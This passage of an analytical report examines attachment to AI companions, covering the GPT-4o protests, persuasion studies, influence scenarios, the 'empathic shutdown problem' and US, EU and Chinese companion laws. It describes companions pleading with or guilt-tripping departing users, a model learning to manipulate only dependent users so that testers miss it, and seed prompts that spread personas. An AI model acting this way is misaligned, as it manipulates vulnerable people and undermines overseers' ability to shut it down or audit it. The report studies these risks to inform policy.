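The GPT-4o protests are good evidence that thousands of people can become attached to one model, but weak evidence that millions can, because everyone in Wu's sample had used a protest hashtag and the average account posted about ten times.

A better objection is that people bond with a character, not a model. One user in Lai's sample mourned a companion called Hugh, and another said, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Hugh and Rui presumably had different histories and manners, so nobody could count on them to give the same advice.

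Both companions ran on GPT-4o, and OpenAI took both away with a single decision. It could also have changed both overnight by altering the model's instructions. Thousands of users could each feel that they had a unique companion while one company controlled all the companions. A company's potential influence therefore depends more on how many people have companions that rely on it than on how many are attached to any one character.

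### Whether attached people do what the model asks

This is still the least certain premise. The most direct evidence for it is the link between attachment and harm in conversations with Claude, but that link may largely reflect users' vulnerability.

A bond may also add little because unfamiliar chatbots are already so effective. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, published in April 2026, reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. An AI spent about seven minutes trying to persuade some participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform or the treatment of pigs. To sign, they had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. A control group talked to an AI about something neutral, such as recycling.

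| Outcome | Effect compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Signing the petition, first experiment | +12.8 points |
| Signing the petition, second experiment | +19.7 points |
| Share of a bonus donated to the organisation, first experiment | +4.9 points |
| Keeping a donation with the organisation instead of switching charities, first experiment | +11.3 points |
| Choosing the organisation for a small donation, second experiment | +6.1 points |

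An effect of 19.7 percentage points means about one extra signature for every five people who talked to the AI. Nobody in the control group was asked to sign during a conversation, so part of the effect may come from being asked. The participants were also paid to take part, and signing a petition takes little effort.

The AI also changed attitudes, but the approaches that changed them most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero, but with so few data points, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate one. The correlations also concern strategies rather than individual people, so they don't show that those who signed had kept their old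 opinions.

Other results suggest that the effects on attitudes and on signing have different causes. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes and the worst way to get signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments raised it by 20.6. An AI that could combine all the strategies did best, at 23.7 points. The AI mostly changed the attitudes of people who did not yet support the petition, but it increased signing mostly among those who already did.

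Users who love GPT-4o already want to keep it, so a message from the model urging them to oppose its removal would only have to turn that support into action. Getting them to support a tax cut they disliked would be much harder.

The researchers also suggest that the main difficulty in using AI to change behaviour may be getting people to talk to it at all. People already talk to companion apps, so the wider argument doesn't depend entirely on a link between attachment and compliance.

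### Whose aim the influence would serve

Influence through a bond could serve a company, a state or other outsider, or the model itself. They would face different obstacles.

| Who has the aim | How they could reach attached users | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The company | By changing the instructions or training of all its companions | Staff who object, leaked instructions, and users who side with the companion against the company |
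| A state | By putting pressure on a company under its control | Suspicion abroad, and rival models from other countries |
| Another outsider | By breaking into a company, posing as a companion, or spreading prompts that change how one behaves | Usually has to win over users one at a time |
| The model | By influencing the conversations it is already having | Its copies need a shared goal, and the company can retrain or withdraw it |

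Some companies and states already shape what AI models tell people about politics. Knox and colleagues cite reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 misrepresents the status of Taiwan and the treatment of the Uyghurs. They also cite an instruction that limited what xAI's Grok mentioned about Donald Trump and xAI's owner, Elon Musk. Neither example involves attachment, but a companion built on such a model could have the same slant.

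The GPT-4o campaign suggests that a company may find it hard to use people's attachment to a model for its own ends. Users were loyal to GPT-4o and furious with OpenAI. If the model had suddenly started telling them that GPT-5 was better, many would probably have suspected that OpenAI was behind the message. A company would have more success with messages that don't seem to come from it, such as a companion's casual remark that a proposed law might take it away from the user.

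An outsider who doesn't control the model could still use a seed. Lopez found that about half the seeds she tried brought out the expected kind of persona, even on GPT-5. Most seemed fairly harmless, but one set included explicit instructions to change the user's basic view of reality. Anyone could write a seed that also included requests for money or political support, and people who believed in these personas might paste it into their own chatbots.

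There is much less evidence that a model has recruited users for an aim of its own. Training can give a model habits such as pleading, and a plea not to leave may lead a user to protect the model even if the model didn't plan it. *Persona Parasitology* makes a related point about personas that spread from user to user. A persona can sincerely favour peaceful coexistence and still be part of a pattern that spreads aggressively, because the versions that survive are the ones that get people to copy them.

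A pattern in AI output can spread without any intent behind it, which weakens the objection that models want nothing but does not fully answer it. The patterns that spread are those that get users to post, such as mystical manifestos, and there is no reason to expect those users to become good at influencing a government. To influence one deliberately, a model would need a goal that stayed the same across many separate conversations.

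### People in useful positions

Lemoine's case shows that an employee of a powerful company can take serious risks for a chatbot, but also that one such person may achieve little. He lost his job, and Google did not accept his view of LaMDA.

Knox and colleagues are more concerned about whether people who care about an AI companion would be willing to shut it down, even if they thought it was dangerous. They call this the "empathic shutdown problem." AI safety researchers have long asked a related question, whether a machine would itself resist being shut down. Knox and colleagues compare users' reluctance to protecting a relative who has committed a crime. They also cite an experiment in which a small robot fearfully objected to being switched off. More participants left the robot on when it objected than when it did not, and many of them cited compassion as a reason.

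The August protests were a mild version of this problem. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, which it had recently had to correct for flattery. It had advertised the model's successor as reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". In November 2025 roon called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers it a safety concern in itself when attachment makes users oppose a model's retirement.

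But OpenAI had not withdrawn GPT-4o because of an emergency, and it had commercial reasons to please its subscribers. It retired the model six months later despite more protest. The episode is evidence that attached users can delay a shutdown when the company sees little harm in waiting. A company that believed a model was about to cause a disaster would have much stronger reasons to ignore those users, although a delay of a few days could then matter more.

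### A million users or one official

The influence of AI companions on institutions can depend on who their attached users are, as well as how many there are. Suppose one companion encourages a million attached users to write to politicians about a new law, and raises each person's chance of doing so by half a percentage point. That is a small fraction of the effect on petitions, because writing a letter takes more effort. Suppose another companion advises a single attached official who must decide whether to license a product, and raises the chance of approval from 30% to 50%.

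| | A million users | One official |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in each person's chance of acting | 0.5 points | 20 points |
| Expected effect | 5,000 extra letters | One extra approval for every five such attempts |
| Assumed chance that each person notices and reports it | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected number of reports | 100 | 0.01 |

The letters' effect depends on who receives them. Five thousand letters spread over 500 politicians come to ten each, which few would notice. If they all go to a committee of 20, each member gets 250. The campaign would also be likely to be exposed. There are so many users that about a hundred would report it, even though each is a hundred times less likely to do so than the official.

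The attempt to influence the official would probably stay secret, but someone would first have to find an official with a strong bond to the right companion. If 1% of officials had one, a plan that needed a particular person would usually fail at the start. If any of 200 officials would do, the chance that at least one was attached would be 87%. That official would still answer to colleagues, written rules and perhaps a court. The assumed 20-point effect is also far more speculative than the small effect on the million users, since no experiment has tested anything like it.

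Mass influence and influence on officials call for different evidence. To assess mass influence, researchers need to know whether small effects persist outside paid studies. Average effects are of little use in assessing influence on officials, because a handful of unusual cases would be enough to matter.

### Whether anyone would notice

People often fail to notice when a chatbot influences them in a single conversation. When one covertly promoted sponsored books, most people didn't notice. Outsiders are even less likely to notice, because they can't see the conversation.

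People who think the danger is limited point to public scrutiny, competition and users' own judgement as safeguards. Public scrutiny has an encouraging record of catching changes that affect everyone. Users and journalists spotted the flattery in GPT-4o's April 2025 update within days. Lopez found the spiral personas, named for their fascination with spirals, by reading Reddit. The people involved had made the behaviour public because spreading a persona requires an audience.

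Scrutiny is less effective when a model treats a few people differently, as one model learned to do in the training experiment with simulated users. A tester with a new account might never see what a companion tells someone who has confided in it for a year.

Attached users may not want a rival model, which would limit how much competition protects them. Competition should help because a user can ask another model for a second opinion, and because companies have a reason to expose each other's faults. Only 2.3% of the posts in Wu's study were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o, and Lai also found few accounts of moving elsewhere. Both studies probably underestimate how many people switched, since those who had already done so happily would have had little reason to use the hashtag. Some people also keep the same persona when they switch. Lopez describes users who moved a persona to another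 company's model, often at the persona's own suggestion, and continued much as before.

Users' own judgement may be the strongest safeguard. OpenAI reported that almost everyone had stopped using GPT-4o by January 2026, although free users had no choice. The young woman with the jealous companion kept her boyfriend. People also notice when a friend's advice always benefits the same person or organisation, and a companion that regularly asked for political favours would soon seem odd. The danger is greatest when a request fits what the user already feels, and few requests fit better than a plea to save the companion.

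### Whether attachment will lead to claims for AI rights

Some attached users already want legal or moral protection for AI. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo and colleagues expect such demands to grow and to cause conflict with people who reject them. Their argument doesn't require anyone to be deceived. They describe American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan who named and promoted their bomb-disposal robots, mourned them, and sometimes risked their lives to save them. The soldiers knew the robots couldn't suffer. One explanation for the risks they took is that abandoning the unit's mascot would have reflected badly on them.

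Wu's data offer some support for a link between attachment and such demands. Of the posts that made claims about rights and welfare, 41% also cited trust or an ongoing relationship with GPT-4o, compared with 15% of all the posts Wu could analyse. But Wu's category covers users' rights as well as AI rights, and includes calls for society to respect bonds with chatbots. People who make such calls will naturally mention their own bond, so some of the overlap comes from how the category is defined.

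Leibo and colleagues point out that companies decide how human a companion seems and profit from making it seem more human. Families and courts bear much of the burden of settling the resulting disputes. The researchers therefore want policy to aim at reducing conflict between people rather than protecting the supposed feelings of machines. If a society grants AI some protection to settle a dispute, they want rules against manipulation as well. Otherwise a company could design a companion to appear vulnerable and then benefit from the protection its users demanded.

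Others think this approach avoids the most important question, because if some AI systems can suffer, their welfare matters whether or not people quarrel about it. Commenters on Lopez's post welcomed the campaigns for AI rights, and one warned that treating every claim of consciousness as an infection would make it harder to build AI that shares human values. Lopez was more comfortable with this advocacy than with the personas' other projects, because it was mostly open and was a legitimate way to seek change.

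Users' attachment to AI is poor evidence for or against AI being conscious. The four-week British trial found that a designer can strengthen people's belief that AI is conscious just by changing how a model behaves. The belief may still be true, but the designer's success in strengthening it is no reason to hold it.

As a remedy, Knox and colleagues recommend that companions avoid expressing fear or suffering and reassure users with lines such as "I don't experience distress when offline", unless the designers believe the system deserves moral consideration. Such reassurance would probably reduce the pressure on users to protect the companion. But if nobody knows whether a system has experiences, training it to deny them provides no better evidence than training it to claim them, and a company that wants to switch the system off benefits from the denial.

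## Laws and design rules against emotional pressure

Companies can ignore design advice like this, so lawmakers have begun to write binding rules. Some of the strictest rules protect only children. One way to see what the rules do for adults is to apply them to a companion that replies "I can't live without you" when an adult says they are logging off.

### The United States

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, would do little to stop a companion chatbot from pleading with a user, because nothing in it forbids this. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires an operator to tell adults that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. Every three hours, the operator must also remind users it knows are minors to take a break.

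One provision comes close to prohibiting such pressure by requiring operators to maintain "a protocol for preventing the production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The Character.AI companion's threat to kill itself if its user left is arguably such content, but "I can't live without you" is more likely a figure of speech. Because the provision requires operators to maintain a protocol, one bad reply wouldn't prove a breach. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

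New York's AI companion law has applied since November 2025. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice that the user is not talking to a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day is required, and every three hours after that. The suicide protocol in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* covers only what the user expresses, so it would miss a threat from the companion. Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* reports that only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

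The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the version that passed the House, lists eight "manipulative engagement techniques", including simulating "emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when a user wants to end a conversation, use the chatbot less or delete their account. The bill bans these techniques only if the operator knows that the user is a minor or aims the chatbot at minors. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* describes the same limit in the final law, which takes effect in January 2027. The Nexus of Privacy's *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments* had asked for the ban to cover everyone, because "Many adults are vulnerable too!" Oregon enacted its own law on 31 March 2026 (Gluck, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Morgan Lewis' *Washington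 and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) warns companies that complying with California's law won't be enough in either state, partly because California has no such bans on manipulation.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they test companions for harm to children and earn money from engagement. The FTC used a power that lets it gather information but not forbid anything. To act against a companion's emotional plea as an unfair practice, it would have to show a substantial injury that users couldn't reasonably avoid, and users can avoid this injury by closing the app.

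The agency could instead call the plea deceptive. It has acted against false signs of affection before. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* describes a permanent order against Match Group, a dating company whose "someone likes you" notifications drew people into paying. The order restricts deceptive advertising and makes it easier to cancel. But recipients of those notifications thought a real person might be interested in them, while a companion's user knows that no real person is.

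Courts have decided little in this area so far. The mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy sued Character.AI after he died by suicide following months of conversation with one of its companions. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the company was liable.

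### The European Union

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if their objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. A second ban, with the same harm requirement, covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation".

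A company doesn't have to intend the harm, but it is less clear whether "purposefully" covers a pattern that a model learned from romantic fiction. The requirement of significant harm is the bigger obstacle. In the first Jessie experiment, the guilt-inducing reply kept people about 26 seconds longer than a neutral farewell, which is too little to count as significant harm. A companion that pleaded every night until its user lost a job might qualify, but a regulator would have to show that the pleading caused the job loss.

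Older consumer law probably fits the plea better. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices protects all consumers against aggressive practices. A practice is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice and so leads them to a "transactional decision". Under the Commission's 2021 guidance, continuing to use a service is such a decision. A regulator would not have to prove intent or serious harm, but would have to show that one needy sentence puts significant pressure on an average person.

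The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace that directive. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) quotes its Article 10, which would forbid traders to design online interfaces "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for widespread infringements. Lawyers could still argue over whether a model's reply is part of an "interface". The proposal would let the Commission extend a blacklist of banned designs without a new law, so it could settle that question by adding companions' pleas to users who say goodbye. The proposal also widens the definition of a vulnerable consumer to include someone whose judgement a grave misfortune has impaired. A recently bereaved user might qualify under that definition, but it is doubtful that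 they would under the AI Act's list.

Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed to any of this, or to the KIDS Act, proposed in September. The act would stop both companion apps and general chatbots from simulating relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). These two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*).

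### China

China's Interim Measures for human-like interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026 and protect adults too. Article 8 forbids providers from inducing emotional dependence by excessively pandering to users in ways that damage their real relationships. It also forbids psychological manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions against their own interests. Article 10 forbids providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact or control users' psychology. The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa has published a complete translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

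Article 19 applies most directly to the plea to stay. When a user asks to leave by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, the provider must stop the service promptly and not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. A violation doesn't require proof of intent, harm or even emotion. The main doubt is whether "I think I'll log off now" counts as a request to exit or as ordinary conversation.

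The fines under China's rules are small. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that, where no other law sets a penalty, authorities start with warnings and orders to fix the problem. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can fine it up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or up to twice that if someone's life or health is harmed. An order to shut down the service would be a much greater threat to a large company than these fines. The firm also thinks the rules probably don't apply to providers outside China.

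| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover the plea to an adult? | Main thing to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | In force | Yes, if a goodbye is a request to exit | The reply obstructed the exit |
| EU directive on unfair practices | In force | Probably | Significant pressure on an average consumer |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force | Only in extreme cases | Manipulation and likely significant harm |
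| US federal consumer law | In force | Doubtful | Substantial injury, or a misleading claim that affects choices |
| California and New York laws | In force | No | – |
| Washington law | From January 2027 | No, minors only | – |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | Probably | An interface likely to manipulate |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed | No, minors only | – |

### Reminders that the companion is a machine

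Disclosure is the most common remedy in these laws. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, defended it in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. He accepts that users know they are talking to an AI, but argues that they gradually start treating it as human and that a reminder "interrupts that process".

Much of the evidence suggests that people respond socially to software even when they know what it is. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, in *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, draw on decades of research in which people were polite to computers, or confided in them, while insisting that they knew the computers weren't human. One woman they quote has a companion that says "Don't abandon me." Sometimes she comforts it. Other times she clicks a button to get a different reply, then feels bad because it feels as if she has erased what it said. A notice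 that she is talking to software would tell her nothing new, since she already uses a button that couldn't work on a person.

She may be less sure whether the companion's distress is real. The four-week British trial found that a relationship-seeking model can strengthen people's belief that AI is conscious, and the reminder "this is not a human" doesn't address that belief. Still, Bores's theory remains largely untested. None of the trials lasting weeks randomly assigned users to get reminders or not, though a company could run that comparison on its own customers in a month.

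Many heavy users would never see a break reminder. Judy, the romance-scam victim, chatted for about two hours a night, so she would never have seen a reminder set for three hours. Someone who opens an app ten times a day for twenty minutes at a time wouldn't see one either. China's reminder comes after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins present it as a measure for users who show signs of dependence, but in City-Yuwa's full translation it applies to everyone. A reminder based on total daily use would reach more of the people these laws are meant to protect.

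### Banning guilt, or protecting the exit

A ban on guilt-inducing replies is technically feasible. Flourish's replies contained none, and in Jihong Chen's tests, adding one sentence to a model's instructions almost entirely stopped it from inventing a past.

The benefit could be modest, however. By a rough estimate, guilt accounts for about 13% of the extra time that the tactics produced, and the curiosity hook for about 31%. The estimate combines how often each tactic appeared in De Freitas and colleagues' audit with how long it delayed people in their first experiment. Washington's clause on simulated distress would cover guilt but not the curiosity hook, though its clause on statements that discourage breaks might cover some hooks. The people in the experiment had just met Jessie, and guilt may well matter more to users who love their companion.

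Training for engagement might also replace one tactic with another, as happened when Williams and colleagues filtered out a model's lies. A rule like China's Article 19 is harder to get around because it covers what the app does after a user says goodbye, whatever emotion the reply expresses. Hiniker and colleagues go further and propose banning engagement optimisation altogether.

### Advertising and sales inside the chat

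The European Policy Centre's *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* calls for the Digital Fairness Act to restrict advertising in AI products that people use for emotional support. The Commission's narrower proposal would ban advertising based on profiles if the trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor, or if the profile uses especially sensitive data, such as data about health. An advertiser could therefore not use a confession of depression to target advertising, but might be allowed to use a confession of loneliness. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, which the proposal's article on advertising leaves out.

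Since "Sponsored" labels did little to protect people in the book-choice experiment, limiting the advertising itself looks more promising than adding labels. Some limits directly address using the relationship to sell things. Washington's list includes asking minors for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". The Digital Fairness Act would also require apps to show the real price of anything they sell for virtual currency. All five apps in the audit by Rauh and colleagues used virtual currency.

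Article 16 of China's rules forbids providers from giving users' conversations to third parties without clear consent, unless another law allows it. This would matter if a companion company were sold, because its users' conversations are among its assets.

### Audits and advance warning

To enforce these rules, regulators need to know what companions write in private. The European Policy Centre argues that enforcement will be nearly impossible without systematic monitoring. It adds that studying a chatbot's harms in a clinical setting would make the chatbot a medical device under EU law, which discourages the research regulators need.

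Outside auditors could copy De Freitas and colleagues' method. If an app pleads after 1% of goodbyes, auditors who run 200 test conversations have an 87% chance of seeing it happen at least once. The method would fail if the app pleaded only with its most dependent users, as one model learned to do in training. To detect this, auditors would need test accounts with months of confiding conversations, or access to real chats with users' consent.

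The reports that current laws require from companies are less revealing. California's reports, due from July 2027, may cover only referrals and protocols related to suicide. Chinese providers must assess the safety of their own services before launch, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment includes hours of use and complaints, and officials can inspect a provider that skips it.

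China also requires providers to give advance notice before shutting down a service, or to announce the shutdown promptly if advance notice is impossible. The rules don't specify how far in advance providers must give notice. They also don't require notice of changes to a companion's personality, so they probably wouldn't have covered Replika's removal of erotic role-play in 2023.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o twice, giving notice only the second time, and campaigners posted even more that time. This suggests that notice doesn't prevent distress or protest, though it gives people time to save what they value. China's rules also give users the right to copy their chat histories, which should weaken a company's hold on users because they can leave without losing years of conversation.

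### Comfort, choice and abrupt distance

The features that worry lawmakers also comfort people. The Stanford workshop report that Linthicum presents lists possible benefits including less loneliness, a safe place to explore one's identity, and practice at social skills. A rule against creating "emotional dependencies" could threaten these benefits, because a companion that comforts people well will make some of them want to return. Roeingh asks how a provider could test for a dependency that may take months to appear.

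Vague definitions make this worse. Hiniker and colleagues include lines similar to "I'm here if you ever want to talk" among their examples of chatbots isolating users, and under Washington's law such lines could count as prompting a minor to return for emotional support, although a good friend would write the same thing. The Nexus of Privacy wanted to ban chatbots from using the word "I" with users. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026) call for clearer definitions in China's rules, combining a general description with a list of examples. They also criticise the rules for using a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable, and want mental state to count as well. But to apply that test, an app would have to assess its users' mental health, which would intrude considerably on their privacy.

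Many adults choose these relationships knowing what they are. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) compares a draft of China's rules with the New York and California laws. It concludes that the American approach leaves such bonds to the individual and allows intervention mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm, while China's treats users as vulnerable and evaluates the bond by its effect on their wider social life. Participants in the Stanford workshop disagreed about when protecting adults becomes paternalism.

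This objection is much weaker against a rule that only stops an app from resisting when a user says goodbye, because the user has already chosen to leave. The difficult case is an adult who asked the app to play a jealous lover and enjoys the protests. A law could let adults turn on that kind of role-play, as long as one plain command always ended it.

Users can also be hurt when a companion suddenly becomes distant. Replika's users grieved when their companions turned cold overnight, and the woman who declared her love to DeepSeek said its gentle refusals hurt her. China's rules require a conspicuous reminder that the companion is artificial once a user shows signs of excessive dependence, which may be when the user is least able to bear it. A ban on pleading doesn't have to make companions cold, since Jessie's neutral farewell was friendly and still let people leave.

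Weakening an attachment that has already formed is harder. Kirk and colleagues' steering vector can make a model less relationship-seeking in small steps, so researchers could make the change over several weeks for one group of users and overnight for another. They could then compare how distressed each group was and how likely its members were to look for another companion.
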